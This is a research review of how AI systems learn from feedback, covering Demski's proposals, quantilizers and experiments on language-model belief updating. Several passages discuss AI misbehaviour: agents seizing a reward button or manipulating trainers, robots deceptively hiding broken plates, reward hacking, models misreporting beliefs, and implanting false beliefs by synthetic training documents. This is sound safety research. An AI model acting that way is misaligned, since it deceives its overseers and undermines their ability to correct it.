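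Developers of language models already use a limited kind of process-level feedback. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists process reward models, which score the steps of an answer, alongside models that score outcomes, language models acting as judges, and signals such as a model's own certainty. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), a language-model judge scored the beliefs an agent stated at every turn. Accuracy rose in eight of nine settings, by 13.0% on average, compared with training on outcomes alone. The reward may not account for all of the gain, since only the agents that received it had to state their beliefs. The judge is also a separate level that the feedback does not reach, an arrangement that *Four Motivations* warns against.

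Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda in 2021, doubted that language has a single correct usage for a learner to move toward, since good journalism and good fiction follow different norms. This weakens the language example more than the agenda's requirements, because a program could learn many sets of norms from imperfect corrections. Jérémy also raised a more serious doubt about whether learning can cover all the levels at once. It could do so only if the levels together contained a limited amount of useful information, and two systems that examine their own reasoning might still reach different conclusions about how to read feedback.

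Another early reader objected that people are poor judges of abstract reasoning because they tend to miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. The same reader thought that a merely adequate method of interpreting feedback might be enough for a safe system. Sharing lessons between levels partly answers the first point, because most of the feedback could then concern concrete cases. But sharing would also spread the teacher's mistakes, so it helps only if the program can recognise a mistaken correction.

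### Recursive quantilizers

Demski sketched a design based on quantilizers to show that the requirements were not impossible. A quantilizer starts with a "safe" distribution of actions, such as those a cautious person might take, and ranks them by an imperfect measure of value. It then picks at random from the top fraction q rather than taking the best one. If the safe distribution leads to catastrophe with probability c, the quantilizer does so with probability at most c/q. If c is one in a million and q is 1%, the limit is one in 10,000.

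In the recursive version, quantilizers also choose the measure of value, the safe distribution and the fraction q. Each candidate is a program that supplies all three as well as an answer to the user's question. The system draws three candidates, takes the measure of value from one, the safe distribution from another and q from the third, and quantilizes to produce a new candidate. The goal is a distribution over candidates that this step leaves unchanged, so that adding another level would make no difference.

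By Demski's own assessment, the design fails two of the requirements. It does not allow reinterpretable feedback, because the way it translates a teacher's comment into an update stays fixed whatever it later learns about teachers. It also does not provide whole-process feedback. Malign candidates in the first generation could select innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear. A teacher who updated against the malign candidates in the final distribution would achieve nothing, because they would be gone. Updating against them directly in the first generation would work, but the system would not generalise from it.

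As a remedy, *Recursive Quantilizers II* proposes applying people's feedback literally in the first round and letting later rounds interpret it more freely. A strong enough correction then always has some effect, but the system can still decide that a teacher meant something else. However, Demski thinks that in a practical version with gradual training, a half-trained system could easily start to ignore feedback on matters where it is sure that people are wrong.

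Repeating the procedure can also weaken the limit on risk. If each round's output served as the next round's safe distribution, the limit would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100 and then to 1, which excludes nothing. Better candidates might make each round safer than the one before, but Demski had no proof that they would improve fast enough, and began to doubt that quantilizers were the right place to start.

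### Complete and partial feedback

In 2024 Demski stated a simpler condition in terms of logical induction. An agent has complete feedback if its trainer can insert any trader into the market that sets its beliefs. The trainer can then influence any belief, including one about how to reason, and can oppose an existing trader by adding one that always places the opposite orders. With partial feedback, the trainer can correct only some propositions, such as those about rewards and sense data, and the agent infers the rest.

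Demski argues that partial feedback always leaves some bad hypotheses that the trainer cannot remove. Suppose an agent receives a reward whenever a person presses a button. One hypothesis is that rewards depend on what the person values, and another is that they depend on the button being pressed. If the person presses it only for good work, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1:1 however long training lasts. If the person ever presses it by mistake, the evidence favours the second hypothesis. An agent that acts on that hypothesis has a reason to seize the button. With complete feedback, the trainer could tell the agent directly that the second hypothesis is the wrong way to think about rewards.

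*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about honesty. In one of its examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can check its answers about those measurements, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining. One agent might give its best guess about the sun, while another gives the answer that the evaluators would mark as correct. If every evaluation in training is right, the two can receive the same marks. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even with perfect feedback. It does not show that the other agent is more likely, and it leaves open whether feedback on how an agent reaches its answers, which Demski's proposal would add, would do better.

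*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a method of testing for such agents by changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and measuring how far its behaviour follows. Suppose a model comes to believe that its grader rewards one way of writing a loop, and switches to it. The model may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users prefer that style too. The new beliefs therefore have to distinguish what the grader rewards from what users prefer.

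A reader of Demski's proposal objected that edits of this kind may not last. If a trainer inserts a belief that makes a system's predictions less accurate, and training keeps adjusting the system to make them more accurate, the training will tend to counteract the edit. Demski had argued earlier in the exchange that accuracy alone cannot exclude dangerous hypotheses, because a system trained only to predict can learn to use its predictions as actions. That is a good reason to want the edits, but it does not show that they will last. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which tests whether models keep inserted beliefs under challenge and apply them to related tasks, gives some reason for caution. Inserting beliefs about reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) by training on synthetic documents did not protect models from the wider misbehaviour that training on reward hacks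 can cause.

The same reader allowed an exception for predictions that make themselves true, as when an agent stands up because it expects to. Expecting to stay seated would have been just as accurate, so a trainer who favours one over the other is not working against the training. The button hypothesis is a harder case. In an exchange about the 2020 agenda, Demski accepted that it may predict rewards more accurately than the hypothesis a trainer wants. The trainer's edit would then favour a hypothesis that the predictive loss would penalise.

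Complete feedback also gives an agent a possible reason to manipulate its trainer. If the agent expects to hear tomorrow that staying still is best, it may as well stay still today, so it could change what it counts as best by influencing what it will hear. Demski proposes that the agent learn which feedback is legitimate and ignore feedback it would get by manipulating people. The trainer would have to teach it this distinction, which Demski does not define. Jeffrey had the same difficulty when he restricted Reflection to reasonable changes of mind. An agent with a mistaken idea of legitimacy might also modify itself to ignore genuine corrections, and Demski leaves open how to prevent both problems at once.

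### Evidence and prediction as matters of degree

In 2025 Demski argued that evidence and prediction are the same kind of thing. When Alice buys a share at 40 cents, she is predicting that its price will rise. Her purchase also helps set the price, so it is evidence about whether an earlier buyer at 35 cents was right. Even the judge who settles a bet can be treated as a trader with unlimited money who will always buy the winning side for $1. Demski uses "judgement" for anything that serves as evidence, prediction, or both.

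Certain evidence is then an extreme case. Take the market with one sentence, where a trader buys 0.8 − p shares at price p, and add a teacher who thinks the sentence 95% likely and buys k × (0.95 − p) shares. Their orders cancel at

p = (0.8 + 0.95k) / (1 + k).

The price is 87.5 cents if k is 1 and 92 cents if k is 4, and it approaches the teacher's 95 cents as k grows. The teacher's opinion and the weight behind it are separate quantities, and conditionalisation corresponds to an opinion of 100% with unlimited weight. Demski thinks it is safe to give a trader unlimited money if no one can exploit the trader, as when it settles each proposition at 0 or 1 and never revises that value.

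This view suits questions for which nobody has an answer key. In ethics, a philosopher's intuition about a particular case counts against a theory that contradicts it, but a good enough theory can also lead the philosopher to give up the intuition. Demski applies this to training language models. Such training works well in mathematics because a checker can determine whether an answer is right. On less clear-cut questions, a judgment of the final answer may be no more reliable than the arguments for that answer, so the judgment and the arguments should each be able to correct the other.

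One critic replied that such a process has nothing to ground it. Proofs eventually correct the market's prices in mathematics, but in philosophy, people who start with different intuitions could reach different conclusions, even on questions that seem to have objective answers. The theory of logical induction partly supports this objection, since two inductors can disagree forever about a sentence that no proof will settle. Goodman answered C. I. Lewis that a starting point needs some credibility of its own but not certainty. This explains why it can be reasonable to begin with intuitions, but it does not show that people who begin with different ones will come to agree.

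### Feedback as a noisy choice

A Bayesian designer can accept many kinds of feedback without giving up likelihoods. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does to guide a robot as a choice among options, made by someone who usually but not always prefers the better one. If r is a possible reward function, the probability of choosing option c is

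P(c|r) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all the options c′),

where r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that the option stands for. The number β measures how reliable the person is. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option.

Suppose a person compares two routes for a robot and picks the first. One hypothesis gives the routes rewards of (1, 0) and the other gives them (0, 1). If β is 1, the probability of this choice is e/(e + 1), about 0.73, under the first hypothesis and 1/(e + 1), about 0.27, under the second. The likelihood ratio is e, about 2.7:1, so a robot that started with even odds becomes 73% confident in the first hypothesis. If β were 3, the same choice would give a ratio of about 20:1.

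The formula resembles Bissiri and colleagues' update, with β in place of w, but here dividing by the sum over the options makes the result an actual probability for the person's choice. The robot works out a ratio from a model of the teacher, instead of taking one from the teacher as it would with virtual evidence. For each kind of feedback, the designer has to specify the options and the behaviour that each stands for.

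| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two routes | The chosen route |
| Switching the robot off | Off, or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| An instruction | Any instruction the robot can interpret | A random choice among the behaviours that obey it |
| Reward or punishment | Either one | What the robot did, or what the person expected instead |
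| The state of a room | Any state it could have been in | What people did in the past to produce that state |

The list of options serves the same purpose as Shafer's protocol. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. The list also affects how much a choice reveals. Suppose a person switches a robot off, and the robot has to infer whether they dislike the task or only the way it was doing it. Either way, carrying on is worth 0 and stopping is worth 1. A push in the right direction would be worth 2 if they like the task and 0 if they do not. If the person could only have switched the robot off or done nothing, switching it off is equally likely under both hypotheses. If they could also have pushed it, then with β at 1 switching it off has probability 0.24 if they like the task and 0.58 if they do not,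 a ratio of about 2.4:1 for dislike. Jeon and colleagues suggest using a person's choice of feedback type as evidence in this way.

This approach provides uncertain feedback and, to some extent, reinterpretable feedback. A robot that is unsure of β can learn that a teacher is careless and then give that teacher's old corrections less weight. But the formula stays fixed. Demski objected to a similar suggestion, that an AI should start by assuming that people are trying to communicate with it, because a system given a particular model of communication may never get beyond it. Jeon and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot that adapts using a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

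Their method seems the better choice when a designer can list the options and say roughly what each one means, as is possible for most feedback about a robot's behaviour. It helps less with a comment such as "that is a bad way to think about the problem", because someone would first have to say which ways of thinking the teacher had in mind and how to score them.

### Which kind of feedback to ask for

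Most training of language models from human feedback uses comparisons between pairs of outputs. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and argues that comparisons are a very narrow selection of the possible kinds of feedback. It classifies feedback along nine dimensions, such as whether it concerns actual or hypothetical behaviour, and lists seven qualities to judge it by, including how easy it is to give and how informative it is. Even similar kinds of feedback can require different things from a teacher. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as showing good behaviour from scratch, and a correction as improving on something the agent has already done.

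In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful for fine-tuning. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, measuring how much of the space of possible reward functions remains after each kind of feedback. With only five queries, demonstrations left the smallest space, because a demonstration implies that the person preferred the demonstrated behaviour to every alternative, while a comparison excludes only the rewards that favour the other option. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest space, since they can rank any behaviour against any other.

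They also prove that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. For example, a robot that has only worked in a house with one route to the kitchen cannot learn from demonstrations whether its owner minds it crossing the carpet. Their algorithm therefore chooses informative environments first and then queries within them. It did better in new environments than a method that spread the same number of queries evenly.

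### What the evaluator believed

A noisy-choice model can still go wrong if the person giving feedback did not see what happened. In a 2017 simulation, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded it when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had succeeded. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) identifies two results of ignoring an evaluator's limited view, deceptive inflation and overjustification. Suppose a robot tidies a kitchen and its owner judges the work from the doorway. The robot may hide the broken plates, which is deceptive inflation, or waste time lining up clean plates where the owner can see them, which is overjustification.

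*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting the feedback according to what the evaluator believed had happened. If the evaluator thought the robot hand had grasped the ball, the praise is evidence that they value grasping. In the paper's model, the evaluator values certain features of the robot's behaviour and scores it by adding up the values of the features they believe are present.

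Suppose the owner cares whether the plates are clean and whether they are unbroken. From the doorway, the owner always believes both are true and gives the robot 5 points. This score determines what the two features are worth together, but not how much each is worth. If the owner later sees plates they believe are clean but broken, and gives 2 points, then clean plates are worth 2 and unbroken ones 3. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

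The result assumes that the designer knows what the evaluator believed on each occasion, which is rarely true. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of the evaluator's beliefs is enough if it can represent every pattern of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations, but have not tested this. The interpretation of people's feedback would then depend heavily on how the AI model represents people, so an error in that representation could pass unnoticed into everything the system learned from them.

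Teachers can also misjudge what a learner has learned. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes a program that learns a card-sorting rule from a person and checks for signs of this mistake. If the teacher acts as though the program has already worked out that the rule concerns shape, the program can tell them that it has not ruled out the cards' fill. The teacher can then choose a more useful example, which the program could not have obtained by reinterpreting the old ones.

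## 2024 to 2026: tests of how language models change their probabilities

A teacher can change a language model's answers by adding text to the prompt, which is everything the model reads before it replies, or by training the model further. Adding text leaves the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged, so the effect doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Further training changes the weights and can affect the model's reply to any later prompt.

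A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives a probability for any longer text. The probabilities after a prompt are conditional on that prompt, so in a trivial sense a model always conditionalises, but this doesn't guarantee that its probabilities behave like credences about the world. The probability a model gives to "guilty" after the evidence and the probability it gives to the evidence after "guilty" are computed from different prompts, and nothing guarantees that they are consistent.

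### Continuing a series of coin tosses

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In one test, they showed a model 50 coin tosses and had it continue the series, adding each simulated toss to the prompt. As with martingale posteriors, which Holmes had helped to develop, the simulated tosses should not change the forecast on average, so the model should give heads the same average probability at toss 51 and at toss 100.

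The tests covered Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Over 25 simulated coin tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Over 100 tosses, models fell outside that range more often. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on a short continuation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

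Long continuations are a severe test because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each toss has a 22% chance of making at least one error within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore focused on short continuations and looked for large violations.

The results count against the view that these models learn from examples like a Bayesian who thinks the order of the tosses is irrelevant. They are weaker evidence that the models are incoherent. A model's forecast for toss 100 must equal the average of its later forecasts for that toss, because the model multiplies token probabilities. The models failed a further requirement, that the forecasts for toss 51 and toss 100 be the same. A coherent reader could also fail it if they suspected that the coin was wearing down or that the text would soon change subject.

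*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies a similar test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. A model answers the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt, and the researchers calculate the exact probability of each option. These probabilities drift in the early rounds. The drift is harder to justify than drift in a series of tosses, because the question has one answer and the only new information is the model's own earlier answers.

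### Entrenchment and overreaction

A model that reasons in writing before it answers also reads its own output. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether this moves its opinions in a predictable direction. They fitted a line to many changes of belief,

change in belief = constant + M × earlier belief,

and called the slope M the Martingale Score. A score of zero means that the earlier belief does not help to predict the change. If M is 0.1, a belief of 0.9 will on average rise by 0.08 more at each step than a belief of 0.1, so opinions move further in the direction they already lean. He and colleagues call this entrenchment.

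Researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models on forecasting questions, debates about values from an online forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for debates about values. Asking the models to think critically hardly changed the overall average. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, no score differed significantly from zero.

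A positive score does not by itself prove incoherence, because the martingale condition concerns what an agent expects, while the score depends on what happens across many questions. Suppose a cautious forecaster says 70% about events that happen 90% of the time and 30% about events that happen 10% of the time. If careful thought then reveals the answers, the 70% beliefs will rise by 20 points on average and the 30% beliefs will fall by 20. The score is 1, although the forecaster's only fault may be a prior that was too cautious. He et al. have some evidence against this explanation. In forecasting, higher scores went with worse accuracy, and at a score of about 0.04 the models did worse than someone who always says 50%. Accuracy can't be checked this way on questions of value, which have no known answers.

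Models can also overreact to evidence. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeatedly choose experiments in chemistry and protein design and see the results. The models overreacted to the results on every dataset. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones. This happened even when the researchers disguised the chemistry as a choice among things like cars and trees, so it did not depend on what the models knew about chemistry.

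Akke and colleagues first had to correct the score for errors in measuring beliefs. Suppose a model's credence is always 0.5, but each measurement gives 0.4 or 0.6 at random. After a reading of 0.6, the next reading is 0.1 lower on average, and after a reading of 0.4, it is 0.1 higher. The score is then −1, which wrongly suggests a large overreaction. The models still overreacted after the correction. Random errors of this kind lower the score, so they cannot explain the positive scores reported by He and colleagues.

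The two findings are compatible. The models that He and colleagues tested reasoned about a question mostly without new evidence, while those that Akke and colleagues tested received new data at every step. A model could give too much weight to its earlier opinion in the first setting and to a few noisy measurements in the second. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in any of these experiments, dates from March 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

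### Updates and the model's own likelihoods

Predictable drift is a fault in the direction of change. Checking the size of a single change requires knowing how strong the evidence was, and several tests get their estimate of that strength from the model itself.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared models' updates with the odds form of Bayes' theorem. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the speaker's remark that they prefer "social observers". Using separate prompts, the researchers measured the model's odds between the two writers before and after the remark, and the probability it assigned to the remark given each writer. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and under Bayes' theorem the log odds should change by its logarithm.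 Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the actual and predicted changes across 6,460 cases.

The coefficient generally rose with model size. It was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. But every model changed its probabilities too little. On the line fitted to the Llama model's results, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10:1 multiplied the odds by only about 3. The coefficient is a correlation, so it does not measure this shortfall. A model whose log odds always changed by half as much as they should would still score a perfect 1. The largest model tested had about 15 billion weights, and none had received the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

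Extreme answers can make such a test too easy to pass. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude, like people in an earlier experiment, gave posteriors similar to those calculated from their own priors and likelihoods. In one of its studies, however, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. The posterior then has to be 100% whatever the prior, so a model that habitually gave extreme answers would appear to follow Bayes' rule.

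In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) first tested whether language models give probabilities that allow a Dutch book. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and the older Qwen 2.5 for probabilities of related future events. When each question had its own conversation, usually more than half of the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book. When a model answered all the related questions in one conversation, and so had access to its earlier answers, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma.

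Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two games. In Twenty Questions, they compared a model's beliefs about a hidden animal with those implied by its own judgments of how likely each answer was. In the other game, the model was given an exact prior and the exact probabilities of experimental results, and had to identify an invented protein from invented experiments. Models that answered without reasoning ended both games giving the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian player did. With reasoning, newer models got the simpler protein problems almost exactly right, and Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers in Twenty Questions.

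A harder version of the protein game had no exact solution. Gemini correctly identified that a simulation was needed, but without a way to run one it sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could run code, it wrote a suitable program and matched the Bayesian player. The researchers had supplied the prior, the likelihoods and the data, so this result shows only that a model can work out what follows from given inputs, which is the part of learning that conditionalisation already covers.

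When the likelihoods come from the model, exact updating may not be desirable. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of having models take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and the rules of thumb often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities do not describe the world accurately. Suppose a model estimates that a symptom is 50 times as likely in people with a disease, when it is really 3 times as likely. If the disease has a prior probability of 10%, exact updating takes the model to 85%, while the right answer is 25%. A model that answered 30% instead of using its own estimate would be less coherent but much more accurate.

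### Is the number a credence?

These experiments measure belief in different ways. Imran and colleagues used token probabilities, and Filbry and colleagues mostly used stated percentages. In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and scored how confident it sounded, and its scores had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human readers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares stated beliefs with estimates from a model's internal activity. *BASIL* (2025), a study of whether models change their estimates to please users, defines a model's belief as the probability it gives when asked and makes no claim about the model's internal states.

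The choice affects what a failed test means. Suppose a model gives a patient a 70% probability of having an infection, then raises it to 80% after reasoning for a while, but would have prescribed the same drugs throughout. If its stated probabilities rise predictably like this across many patients, they violate the martingale condition, but whatever guides its prescriptions may not have changed.

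Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models act on the probabilities they state. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients in four medical settings. Each model stated the probability of a condition in one conversation and, in a separate one, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. If the stated probability captures all the information the model has about the patient, the decision should provide no further evidence of whether the patient has the condition.

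For example, a model might give each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. It then diagnoses the disease in 50 of them, of whom 20 are ill, and rules it out in the other 50, of whom 10 are ill. Its decisions separate the sick from the healthy better than its percentages do, so it was using information that the percentages left out.

Yamin and colleagues found some dependence of this kind in all 16 combinations of model and medical setting, though it was usually small. Using the model's decision as well as its stated probability to predict who was ill reduced the error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. In most cases, the models' choices also changed in a sensible direction as their stated probabilities rose.

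For the better models, a stated probability is a useful though imperfect guide to what the model will do, so drift in stated probabilities is worth taking seriously. A small drift could still come from how a model reports its beliefs rather than from a change in them. The method cannot prove that a stated probability is a credence because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could pass. They also found that the models that did well on these tests were not always the ones with the most coherent probabilities.

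### Training a model to update

Further training can change how a model responds to evidence in later prompts. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes training a model on examples of probabilistic updating. Linlu Qiu and colleagues applied this method to recommending flights. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the assistant must infer how much the user cares about each.

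In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined two of the resulting models, both versions of Gemma 2. One had learned to imitate the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes, and the other had learned from the flights that users preferred. The researchers also estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity.

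| Test | Trained on the Bayesian's recommendations | Trained on the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation agrees with the Bayesian's | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Agreement if an exact formula chooses from the model's internal beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Recommendation responds correctly to an inserted belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |

Right answers are probably worse training data because, in the early rounds, they depend on preferences nobody could yet know, so training on them rewards lucky guesses. The Bayesian assistant's recommendations depend only on the evidence so far. But the first row measures agreement with this assistant, which one of the models had learned to copy, so it partly measures how well the copying worked.

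The last row is better evidence that the model uses beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues took the average internal activity from cases where, for example, the user clearly wanted a cheap flight, and mixed it into the model's activity in a new case. The first model's recommendations usually changed when the Bayesian's would have and stayed the same when the Bayesian's would have stayed the same. The second model's recommendations matched this pattern about as often as expected by chance. Mixing in random activity of the same strength had almost no effect. This internal state therefore at least influenced the model's choices, whereas a stated percentage might have no connection to them.

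What the models learned still came from the designers, who decided which preferences were possible and assumed that users always choose the flight they like best. When the researchers replaced three of a user's choices with random ones, both models agreed with the Bayesian assistant less often.

### Training a model to believe something false

Training can also implant a particular belief. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take a claim for granted, and developers train another model on them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how deeply models believe such claims and what makes the documents effective. The researchers started with poor documents, some with unfilled blanks such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent and stating the claim directly helped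 a great deal, while making them realistic mattered much less. Replacing invented institutions with famous ones, or removing every sign of authority, made little difference.

A careful Bayesian reader, by contrast, would treat a report from a reliable source as stronger evidence than one from an unknown source, and thousands of documents from one program as only slightly stronger evidence than a few. Garber's ten identical glances at a cloth likewise count for little more than one. This kind of training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the documents better, with no explicit step that estimates how likely the documents would be if the claim were false.

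Beliefs from training also seem to hold better than beliefs from a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim, with one model trained to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as true. Marking the claim for this model worked better than telling an ordinary model the claim. But when a user kept disputing the claim over several turns, the model gave it up more easily than the models trained on documents did.

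Resistance of this kind is valuable only if the claim is true. A model that had learned from 10,000 documents about a bridge that does not exist might give consistent odds on the bridge's length, update those odds by Bayes' theorem after reading about a new survey, and plan a route across it. The model could pass every test of coherence described here, but its users could not follow the route.
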